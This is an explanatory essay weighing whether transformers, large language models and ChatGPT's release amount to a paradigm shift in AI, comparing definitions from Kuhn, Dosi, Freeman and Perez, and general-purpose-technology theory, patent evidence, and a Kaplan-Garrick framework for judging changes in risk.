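# Whether Transformers and the Public Reaction to ChatGPT Amount to a Paradigm Shift in AI

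## What is claimed, and the events behind the claim

Many researchers, journalists and executives hold that artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through a paradigm shift, meaning a change so basic that older ways of building and judging the technology no longer apply. They usually point to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and to the money companies have since spent on language software built with it. They also cite the number of people who began using this software after OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sceptics answer that only some of this evidence concerns the technology, because public awareness of a system doesn't change what it can do or the damage it can cause.

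On the fourth anniversary of the release, The Jerusalem Post's *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever* made the claim in its headline. 凤凰网's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, went further and called the past four years steeper than any technological wave since the Industrial Revolution. Its evidence is how fast people adopted ChatGPT, which had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. But a product can gain users very quickly without being new in kind.

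Other writers argue from the technology itself. Ari Schulman called transformers a new technological paradigm in his summer 2023 *New Atlantis* essay, *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, arguing that one method now works for text, images and sound and that a single system can do many unrelated tasks. Dhar (2023) made a similar case in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, using Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions.

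Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an online audience in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative and that several other companies had much the same technology. Futurism's *It's nothing revolutionary* has the fuller quotation: "It's nothing revolutionary, although that's the way it's perceived in the public." Within days, Microsoft was reported to be putting another $10 billion into OpenAI. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, compared the remark with the investment and concluded that LeCun's account was incomplete, since a well-made application has value too. The two views may be compatible, because LeCun was talking about technique and Microsoft was presumably paying for a product and its audience as well.

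ChatGPT caused real alarm in those weeks. Nieman Lab's *Is text-generating AI an industry killer or just another wave of hype?* (2023) noted that New York City's public schools had already banned it and that the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky had called it a "pocket nuclear bomb". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good, a thread titled *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT* asked whether readers now expected powerful AI sooner. One commenter thought that nearly everything ChatGPT could do had been possible with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, given more effort from the user. Another agreed and said the key difference was the much greater public attention. Another comment in the thread said that even narrow AI would bring "qualitatively new kinds of risks". These opinions conflict less than they seem to. If use grew rapidly while capability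 stayed the same, the remaining disagreement is over whether wider use alone can make a technology more dangerous.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Together, the weights (also called parameters) determine what the network does with an input. A training procedure sets them automatically by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. It replaced the approach used in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which people typed in knowledge as explicit rules. Dhar gives the example of a medical rule that links excess bilirubin to pallor.

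A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which a common piece of software splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and assigns each part a number. The model produces a sentence by selecting a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

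Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to make this prediction from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody needs to label it. Earlier developers had trained a separate network for each task, such as translation, on data that people had labelled for it. Keller and Eisenmann describe it as a surprise that models trained only to predict the next token could go on to solve a vast range of tasks.

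Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pre-trained model. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions. They also collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it to give more of the kind people preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A large language model, or LLM, is a network that developers pre-train on very large amounts of text and then adapt to many uses in these ways. Modern LLMs are built on the transformer, which relates all parts of a text to one another at once, whereas earlier recurrent networks read one item at a time and carried a summary forward.

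### The events, 2012 to 2026

Deep learning had its breakthrough in vision. *What on earth is going on with AI?*, a first-hand account of the machine-learning contests of 2011 and 2012, describes neural networks starting to win them and sometimes beating people at recognising the contents of photographs. The most famous winner was AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The first-hand account's conclusion, after a year of study, was tentative: "still early, but there might be a change". Progress in language was slower. By 2015 deep learning had overtaken the older statistical methods in translation and text classification, but Keller and Eisenmann judge the gains less dramatic than those in vision.

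Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Within a year developers were building large models on it, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across the academic disciplines. BERT, an early example, and its successors soon scored close to 100% on tests of question answering and language understanding that researchers had expected to remain difficult for much longer. With GPT-3, in 2020, one pre-trained model could attempt many tasks from a written request, though at first its users were mostly developers and researchers rather than the general public.

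OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a conversational front end to GPT-3.5, a model it already had. Executives had called ChatGPT a "low key research preview", according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM. *Το ChatGPT γιορτάζει 4 χρόνια*, published by mad.gr, recounts that the model's knowledge stopped in autumn 2021, that it had no live access to the internet, and that it gave wrong answers with complete confidence. GPT-4 came in March 2023, and Schulman reported in The New Atlantis that it scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major standardised academic test.

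Companies began selling reasoning models in late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. These are LLMs fine-tuned further to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on logic and mathematics. In 2025, LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In November, the three largest American developers each released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three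 models in Google's Gemini 4 family to 10, 12 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

Such models can do far more than the chatbot of 2022. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which one engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (AI workers that each did part of the job) for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own disk, keyboard and network drivers. The same model scored 64.9% on a simulated two-armed robot benchmark, against 27.6% for its predecessor, and beat most of the AI systems that engineers had designed to control robots. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI,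 a research group, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

ChatGPT came out more than five years after the transformer and over two years after GPT-3, so the date when the public noticed is a poor guide to when the technique changed. A good deal of what now alarms or impresses people arrived after 2022, with reasoning models and systems that work unattended for days. The abilities of a 2026 model are therefore not proof that ChatGPT's release transformed the dangers of AI.

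### Four questions in one phrase

People who say "paradigm shift" do not agree on when it happened. Keller and Eisenmann use the phrase for the move in machine learning from small, simple models to deep networks with millions of parameters. *LLMs4All* applies it to the neural networks of the 2010s and then again to the transformer of 2017. For Dhar the shift came with large pre-trained systems such as GPT-3, and for the anniversary press it came with ChatGPT. Brockman's remarks would add yet another new era, in September 2026. Some of this is loose talk, but much of it comes from the fact that the phrase runs together four separate questions:

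1. Did the technology change? The evidence is in the designs themselves, and in how much better they perform than the older methods when both get the same data and computing power.
2. Did the research field change? That depends on what researchers work on, which methods they take for granted and what they believe.
3. Did society's attention and money change? Here surveys, press coverage, user numbers and investment are the right things to count.
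4. Did the risks change? An answer has to show that some harm became possible, more likely or more serious, or that one of these went down.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and people who have looked closely often give mixed answers. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, defend the word "paradigm" in what they call a "limited but substantive Kuhnian sense". They argue that the transformer processes its input on a different principle from earlier networks, but that it emerged within deep learning and did not break with it completely. Their claim is about a change in the technology in 2017, so it does not depend on how the public received ChatGPT.

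By one measure, the research field shifted later. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers by topic at the main AI conferences. At ACL, the leading conference on language processing, papers on "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Part of that rise is probably a change of label, since researchers were already working with BERT and other transformers years before the newer term took over. The count shows that researchers rushed to one topic after ChatGPT, but not that their methods changed in the same year.

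According to *Communications of the ACM*, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already investing billions of dollars in machine learning during the 2010s, before ChatGPT, and the shift from government to investor funding is one of the main contrasts between AI in the twentieth century and AI in the twenty-first. Public attention did jump after November 2022, but a widely used technology can have modest effects on its users. Scientists adopted LLMs widely, yet *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that many long-running trends in scientific language, methods and collaboration continued unchanged after 2022.

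Attention misleads most easily on the question of risk, because talk about danger is much simpler to measure than danger itself. *From paperclips to bombs*, for example, found that discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe, turned towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence about the forum, but not about the danger itself. A person can also accept a paradigm shift and still doubt the most extreme risks. In an essay in The New Atlantis, Schulman accepts that there is a new technological paradigm and expects serious social disruption, such as upheavals in jobs, but finds it difficult to imagine a plausible path from these systems to an AI that seizes control of the world.

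Toby Ord, a philosopher who had written a book on threats to humanity's survival, separated the questions more carefully than most in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. He considered in turn the technical shift from game-playing systems to language models, the race between large companies, and the rise in public and government interest. He judged that the technical shift had mixed effects on existential risk, that the racing was bad, and that the improved governance was good. He saw no clear direction for AI risk overall, even though political attention had shifted dramatically in 16 months. Part of his reasoning is now dated. He took some comfort in the fact that language models were not inherently agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, though he expected that people would manage to turn them into agents. Companies now sell such agents as their main products,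 so his early 2024 view that the technical shift was mixed cannot be assumed to hold at the end of 2026.

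## Choosing a definition of a technological paradigm shift

The word "paradigm" came into this debate from the history of science. Economists borrowed it in the 1980s, first for single technologies and then for whole economies. Many people who now call AI a "paradigm shift" mean that it is a general-purpose technology, which is a different concept. Each definition requires different evidence, so transformers and LLMs can meet one but not another.

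### Kuhn: what a research community takes for granted

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, set out his theory of paradigm shifts in 1962. On his account, researchers in a mature field share theories, methods and exemplars, which are model solutions that show what a good problem looks like and how to approach it. Newton's laws of motion played this role in physics. Most research is then "normal science", which fills in the details. Kuhn called results that did not fit "anomalies". When enough important anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and researchers move to new theories and methods that deal with them better. The old paradigm can remain in use alongside the new one, as Newtonian physics does, although it fails for subatomic particles and for objects moving near the speed of light.

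Applied strictly to AI, the definition would require a new exemplar, anomalies that earlier networks could not handle, a loss of confidence, and a replacement. Dhar (2023) identifies four paradigms in AI since the 1960s and gives an exemplar for each. The exemplar for expert systems is hand-written rules. For machine learning it is rules or networks learned from data, and for deep learning it is networks with many layers. The exemplar for the newest paradigm, which Dhar calls "general intelligence", is pre-trained deep networks.

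The first two transitions fit Kuhn's pattern well. Building an expert system could take specialists and programmers years or even decades, and rules that made sense alone gave strange results when combined with many others. Machine learning removed that bottleneck but created another, because people still had to turn raw data into features. For example, someone had to describe an MRI scan in terms such as "inflammation" before the program could use it, whereas deep networks could process the scan directly.

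The third transition is harder to fit. Dhar complains that the earlier systems were narrow. A model trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases, for example, might not work at a nearby hospital. That limitation was real but hardly a crisis. Researchers seem to have moved to pre-trained transformers because these worked better, while confidence in deep learning was still rising.

One of Dhar's own examples shows how quickly an apparent anomaly can disappear. In 2023 he reported that ChatGPT failed a common-sense puzzle. Told that a trophy would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small, the system took "it" to mean the trophy. Dhar listed such puzzles among the challenges for the new paradigm. In the 2024 version in Communications of the ACM, he reported that newer versions of ChatGPT gave the right answer, though no new paradigm had appeared in between. In Kuhn's terms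 this was normal science, so not every failure of a current model should be read as the start of the next revolution.

Critics have long complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many senses. Dhar acknowledges the debate and picks a generic sense, the theories and methods that a community accepts as a guide to inquiry, but he also relies on the narrower idea of the exemplar. If a paradigm is an exemplar, the move from training one network per task to adapting one pre-trained model is a fairly clear change. But a great deal stayed the same if a paradigm covers everything a field takes for granted, including layered networks, adjustable weights and training by repeated correction of errors. It's easy to argue for a shift in the narrow sense and then claim one in the broad sense.

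### The foundation-models report and its critics

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) made the best-known announcement of a paradigm shift in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, published in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. They coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Their examples included BERT and GPT-3.

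They did not base the claim on a new technique. They say that foundation models are "not new" from a technological point of view, since deep networks and self-supervised learning (training in which the right answers come from the data itself) had existed for decades. They name three things that made the new scale possible: better hardware, far more training data, and the transformer, which could use that hardware's ability to do many calculations at once. The transformer is therefore only one part of their paradigm.

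They thought the change had two parts, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a behaviour arises in training without anybody designing it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written description, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Homogenisation means that people use the same tools for more and more purposes. In their history, machine learning led applications to share algorithms, deep learning led them to share architectures, and foundation models led them to share the model itself. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) describes the change similarly, presenting foundation models as deep learning at a larger scale and treating learning from examples in the user's request as the novel behaviour.

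Bommasani and colleagues also date a social turning point to 2019. They write that self-supervised learning with language models had been one subarea of language research among others, but then became the basis for the rest of the field, and using BERT became normal. This claim is close to Kuhn's account because it concerns a community and its habits, and counts of papers and citations can partly test it.

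The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within two months. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argued that the term was new and the approach was not, since researchers had been pre-training large networks and then fine-tuning them since BERT in 2018. They listed seven things that a real foundation for AI would need:

- a running model of what the system knows about the world
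- real-world knowledge that it can reuse
- reasoning about how things relate to one another
- a grasp of how the parts of a phrase make up its meaning
- common sense about time, space and cause
- the ability to draw conclusions from what it knows
- some way to represent human values

They didn't think large pre-trained models supplied these. Asked to continue a story about someone who mixes a little grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is *not* a" with "bird".

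They also worried more broadly that the Stanford group had relabelled an existing method, trusted in future progress without explaining how it would come, ignored useful work from linguistics and older machine learning, overstated the practical effects so far, and encouraged the whole field to focus on one approach. Others were harsher. Marcus and Davis quote Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, who called the models "castles in the air" at the project's own workshop.

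In their reply, Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were poor at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database, and they doubted that the models could convert rupees into Danish kroner. The olympiad results of 2025 and the long software projects of 2026 have made those examples outdated. The complaint about reliability has held up better, as Epoch AI's tests on its own daily work suggest.

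But most of the reply concerns whether these models are a sound basis for intelligence, and a paradigm in Kuhn's sense need not be sound, though it does need a community that works within it. Marcus and Davis partly concede that such a community exists. They share the linguist Emily Bender's worry that exaggerated claims for the models "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research, which would happen only if the field really was reorganising. Their objection to the name is stronger here, because a new label can make a gradual change look sudden. Vision researchers, for example, had been pre-training networks on labelled images for about a decade before anyone spoke of foundation models.

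### Dosi: a way of solving technical problems

Engineers can change how they build something without a major change in theory, and economists have a definition for this case. *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) defines a technological paradigm as a "pattern of solution of selected technological problems" based on selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the ordinary progress within that paradigm.

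A later restatement of the idea is easier to test. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a paradigm as including a body of knowledge, some of it unwritten know-how in people and organisations. It also includes practitioners' shared sense of how to do things and improve them, and a basic model of the product that they keep modifying. Cimoli and Dosi expect measures of the product, such as an aircraft's wing load, take-off weight, speed and range, to improve along regular paths even when prices and market conditions change. A break in this regularity should coincide with a radical change in the underlying knowledge.

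This can be applied to AI by choosing the technical measures that matter, looking for a break in their long-run trend, and checking whether the builders' knowledge changed at the same time. Spending is weaker evidence under this theory, because a paradigm limits the direction of technical change whatever the market offers. A surge in spending may only speed up progress along the existing path. Cimoli and Dosi allow, however, that lasting changes in prices or demand can help decide which of several competing paradigms becomes dominant.

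There is a good argument that LLMs qualify as a paradigm shift under Dosi's definition. Developers used to treat each language task as a separate problem. After 2018 they increasingly worked on one problem, how to train a larger general predictor and adapt it to individual tasks. This changed which problems they selected and how they solved them, which is almost exactly what the definition describes.

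The transformer alone is a less certain case under this theory. Cimoli and Dosi point out that technical change often comes from attempts to fix imbalances that earlier progress created. A faster machine tool, for instance, needs harder cutting materials, which then force changes in other parts of the machine. Deep learning had a similar imbalance, because its chips could do many calculations at once but recurrent networks had to read text one item at a time. On this reading, the transformer removed a bottleneck on a trajectory that deep learning had already set. One could reply that removing the bottleneck made possible a kind of product nobody had been building before. Which reading is better depends partly on the size of the jump in performance, which can be measured.

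### Freeman and Perez: a change in the whole economy

*Structural crises of adjustment, business cycles and investment behaviour*, a chapter by the innovation economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez first published in 1988, sorts technical change into four grades. Incremental innovations are small, steady improvements to existing products and processes. A radical innovation is a new product or process that could not have come from improving the old one. A new technology system is a group of related innovations that changes several industries at once. The top grade, a new techno-economic paradigm, changes how nearly every industry works and forces institutions to adapt.

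The grades help show how much a speaker is claiming. To call the transformer a radical innovation, a speaker needs to show only that nobody could have reached it by making small changes to recurrent networks. The claim that LLMs have started a new economic era is at the top of the scale, and evidence about network design is not enough to support it.

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI is not a technological revolution of its own, writing that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution." She defines a revolution as a cluster of closely linked technologies, usually with a cheap input that every industry uses and a new infrastructure, so a single technology does not qualify. She counts five revolutions since the 1770s, the latest being the information and communications technology (ICT) revolution, which began with the microprocessor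 in the 1970s. She describes AI as a possible third leap within ICT, after the computer and the internet, because it depends on both.

Her closest parallel is plastics, which arrived in the middle of the age of mass production. Nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber entered every industry, displaced many skills and ruined some countries that exported natural materials. Still, they belonged to the mass-production revolution already under way. In the late nineteenth century, electricity also looked like a revolution of its own, but it relied on cheap steel for equipment and long-distance cables.

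Every revolution on Perez's list used what came before it, which weakens her argument from dependence. The age of steel, for example, relied on steam engines. She also says that steel, electricity and early computers each appeared during one revolution and became central to a later one, and she allows that AI might lay the groundwork for a sixth. So AI could be a late stage of the computing revolution today and still be seen in 2050 as the beginning of another. Her view is best read as a judgement about where AI stood in 2024, and as a caution that large effects on jobs and industries don't by themselves prove a new paradigm.

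Definitions on this scale are also hard to test with productivity data. Freeman and Perez expect a mismatch at first between a new technology and the institutions around it, which can hold productivity down for years. Weak productivity figures then count as evidence of an early paradigm, and strong ones as evidence of a mature paradigm. Such a definition therefore needs another test, such as whether firms and public bodies are reorganising around the technology.

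### The tests for a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use and that helps them to invent things of their own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples and named three characteristics:

1. Pervasiveness: many other sectors use the technology as an input.
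2. Potential for improvement: it can go on getting technically better.
3. Innovational complementarities: advances in it make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

Dhar's main claim is that pre-trained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because people can configure one model for many uses that its makers never trained it for. This describes the change from single-task systems well, but it conflates two kinds of generality. A model may answer questions about law, medicine and cooking without making lawyers, doctors and cooks any better at inventing things.

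LLMs are plainly in wide use and have improved a lot since 2022, but it is harder to find evidence for the third characteristic, that they raise the rate of invention elsewhere. The finding that many long-running trends in science continued unchanged after 2022 is some evidence against it, at least for the early years. That finding isn't conclusive, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect innovation to come late when the makers and users of such a technology deal with each other only at arm's length through the market.

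Most technologies have all three characteristics to some extent, so being general-purpose is a matter of degree. The label also doesn't imply a break with the past. Semiconductors, for example, stayed general-purpose through decades of regular improvement. If LLMs qualify as general-purpose, they will be economically important, but whether they began a new paradigm will still be an open question.

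### A test with patents, 2000 to 2016

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to measure a paradigm shift in AI. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, they used patents to examine whether AI was departing from the ICT paradigm or continuing it. They searched the titles and abstracts in a worldwide patent database for AI keywords and linked the results to company records, which gave them 23,915 applicants with about 101,600 AI patent families between 2000 and 2016. (A patent family groups the filings that cover one invention, so each invention is counted once.) They then looked for signs that had accompanied earlier paradigms, such as spread beyond the original industry, turnover among the leaders, young firms, and further invention.

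They found all of them:

| Measure | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents from core ICT industries | about 50% | about 35% |
| Share from service industries outside core ICT | about 12% | 36% |
| Share held by the 50 most active applicants each year | about 50% | below 30% |
| Applicants patenting in AI for the first time | just above 55% (mid-2000s) | almost 70% |
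| Average age of an applicant at its first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |

The ranking of AI patent holders also became much less stable. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next fell from about 0.3 to under 0.1, while for the same applicants' other patents it stayed near 0.85. To test whether AI helps produce further inventions, Damioli and colleagues compared each applicant's non-AI patents in the three years before and after its first AI patent. The average rose 78.7%, from 24.4 to 43.6, compared with a typical three-year rise of 5.9% in the full sample.

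That last result is the least secure. A company that starts patenting in AI may be expanding its research in every field, and that expansion, rather than the AI patent, would then explain the growth. Damioli and colleagues say that their data don't allow a proper comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The gains were also very uneven. The tenth of applicants that already patented most heavily accounted for 79.8% of the additional patents. Three-quarters of applicants had filed practically nothing outside AI beforehand and added about half a patent each.

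The definition of an AI patent also matters. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four definitions, which yield from 60,000 to 600,000 patents and have only 1.36% in common. All four sets show the marks of a general-purpose technology, but these are strongest in a set built with keywords, and Damioli and colleagues also used keywords. The paper also finds that a few firms dominate under every definition. This is compatible with falling concentration, because the top 50 applicants in the Damioli sample, 0.2% of the total, still held 29% of the AI patents over the whole period.

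A larger limit is that the study's data stop in 2016, a year before the transformer. It therefore provides no direct evidence about transformers, LLMs or ChatGPT, and citing it for a paradigm shift in generative AI goes beyond what it examined. If its signs are reliable, they suggest that a change in AI was under way before any of the events that people now usually cite. Damioli and colleagues concluded in a 2024 draft that AI "may indeed generate a paradigmatic shift". The published version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), is a little more careful, adding that AI may instead be a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm, which is fairly close to Perez's position.

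### One paradigm or three

People who agree on what happened can still count no paradigm shift, one, or several, depending on how finely they divide the history. Perez puts everything since the microprocessor into one revolution. Damioli and colleagues mention an interval of 50 or 60 years between new paradigms, which is too long for deep learning, transformers and LLMs to count separately. Bommasani and colleagues separate foundation models from deep learning, as does Dhar. Someone who studies only network designs could reasonably count the transformer as well.

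How large a change must be to count as a paradigm shift matters most when someone bases a forecast on it, as Scott Alexander does in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is responding to people who say that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence, that a new paradigm must come first, and that the danger is therefore far off. He asks how large the new paradigm would have to be, and treats the landmarks on the way to today's models as an evolutionary tree, in which a future system might share a recent ancestor with LLMs or only a distant one.

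He then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years. His list dates deep learning from 2010, so he expects another advance of that size in about sixteen. He estimates a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and the same chance of a deep-learning-sized one within five.

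These figures fit the simplest mathematical form of the rule. If *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Setting this to one half gives *t* = *a*, the median wait. Setting it to three quarters gives *t* = *a*/3, by which time there is a one-in-four chance that the advance has come. The same formula works for the other landmarks on Alexander's list, and the results differ enormously:

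| Last advance of the chosen size | Years since, in 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 56% |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 8% |

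So the forecast depends mostly on which row one picks. Alexander's main point still holds, because the sceptics he is answering usually place the wrong turn at transformers or somewhat earlier, and a one-in-four chance within five years is too high to ignore. But the forecast is a weak measure of how often paradigms change, because each row rests on one interval and people draw up such lists with hindsight. They remember recent advances in detail but only the largest of the old ones, which makes progress seem to speed up. Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, and answers that the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. He thinks the rule probably overstates the wait.

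Another of his arguments complicates Dosi's test. In the past, he says, new paradigms allowed progress to continue when the old method could no longer turn more computing power into better results. If so, a change of method might appear on a graph as an unbroken trend. A smooth curve would then be weak evidence against a paradigm shift, and one would have to look at the methods as well as the performance.

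### Matching the definition to the question

Dosi's definition is the most useful for judging the technology, provided that speakers specify which level of technology they mean. In language software, the strongest candidate for a paradigm shift is the change from training separate networks on labelled data to having developers adapt one pre-trained model, which took place from about 2018 to 2020. The transformer helped to make this change practical, but the release of ChatGPT was not part of it. The case for a paradigm shift in computing as a whole is much weaker.

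Kuhn's definition suits questions about researchers, although AI fits it only loosely because the field had no crisis. The other two definitions concern the economy, and applying them requires many more years of evidence. None of the three uses harm as a criterion.

| Definition | Observation it calls for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paradigm (Kuhn) | Anomalies build up, confidence falls, and researchers adopt new exemplars | Researchers keep their old exemplars, or change them with no crisis beforehand |
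| Foundation models (Bommasani and colleagues) | A few pre-trained models replace many specialised ones, and larger models show abilities nobody designed | Specialised systems remain the best choice for most tasks |
| Technological paradigm (Dosi) | Engineers choose different problems and solve them with new knowledge, usually with a break in technical trends | The same knowledge and problems continue, and extra spending explains the gains |
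| Techno-economic paradigm (Freeman and Perez) | A cluster of linked technologies reorganises most industries and their institutions | AI spreads widely but blends into the existing digital economy |
| General-purpose technology (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg) | Many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and their own research becomes more productive | Use stays narrow, improvement stalls, or the sectors that use it invent no more than before |

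## Defining a change in the risk profile

Judging whether AI became more dangerous requires a separate definition of risk. Two engineers published a suitable one in 1981, after years of public argument over nuclear power.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible event gives a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), in which *s* describes the scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* measures the damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

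*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Risk analysts still use this approach. Paté-Cornell (2025), for example, cites the paper when describing quantitative risk analysis as calculating the probability and consequences of failure scenarios. A technology's risk profile is its set of triplets, so anyone who says the profile changed should be able to name at least one triplet that changed.

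Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. They thought the common definition, probability multiplied by consequence, was misleading because a rare disaster and a frequent small accident can have the same product. One death every year and 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years have the same average, but governments would prepare for them differently.

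They also distinguished a risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, while crossing it in a large liner is not, because the liner is a safeguard. They wrote this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which is more a way of thinking about the problem than a formula for calculation.

### Learning about a risk and changing it

Kaplan and Garrick's treatment of awareness causes difficulty in the ChatGPT dispute. They count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it. They also hold that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have called it safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

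On this view, one could say that ChatGPT's release changed the risk of AI for everyone who learned something from it, which would make the dispute trivial. Keeping the observer's knowledge fixed and varying only the date avoids this problem. To find out whether the risk changed at the end of 2022, an analyst in 2026 would estimate it for October 2022 and again for early 2023, using everything known in 2026 for both estimates. If the two estimates match, people had only discovered a risk that already existed.

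A new scenario on the list does not necessarily mean more danger. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American government analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that nobody can list every scenario and that no finite list deserves trust. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, *s*ₙ₊₁ (where *n* is the number of named scenarios), for everything the analysts had not thought of, and giving it a probability like any other. Moving a scenario from this category to the named list makes the list longer but leaves the danger unchanged. Many of the fears that the public first heard about in 2023 probably lengthened the list in this way, because specialists had been discussing them for decades.

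### Exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the damaging event, including its frequency and strength. Exposure is how many people or systems it can reach, and how often. Vulnerability is how badly they fare when it reaches them. An earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody, but the same earthquake under a city might kill dozens if engineers had reinforced the buildings and thousands if they hadn't.

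In the simplest version, the three multiply:

expected harm per year = events per year × people reached per event × share of those people harmed

This scheme helps explain a triplet's likelihood and consequence. For a chatbot, the hazard might be a confident but false answer about a drug dose. The exposure is the number of people who ask such questions, and the vulnerability is the share who would act on the answer without checking it. A model can therefore become more dangerous without changing, if ten times as many people use it or if its users stop checking. This settles whether wider use alone can make a technology more dangerous, which the early arguments about ChatGPT left open.

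"Public attention" can mean either use or concern. Only use belongs in this calculation, because asking ChatGPT about a dose adds to the exposure, while reading an alarming article about ChatGPT does not.

### How a profile can change

A set of triplets can change in only a few ways. One is by gaining a new scenario, which strictly means that the scenario's probability rises from practically zero. For instance, few criminals could imitate a particular person's voice on the telephone until software made it easy.

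A scenario already on the list can also become much more likely or much more damaging. Estimates for rare events are often off by several times, so an apparent doubling may be noise. A tenfold increase is therefore a reasonable threshold. For harms that happen daily and are well recorded, such as road deaths, a far smaller change would be visible and important.

Finally, the methods for managing the risk may stop working. For example, a fire test may work well on timber. If builders switch to a plastic cladding that passes the test but burns anyway, the likelihood of a fatal fire rises before accident statistics show it. A failing safeguard eventually appears in the triplets as a higher probability, but it deserves a separate check because people can find it before anybody dies. All these changes can also happen in reverse, and a fall in risk counts as a change.

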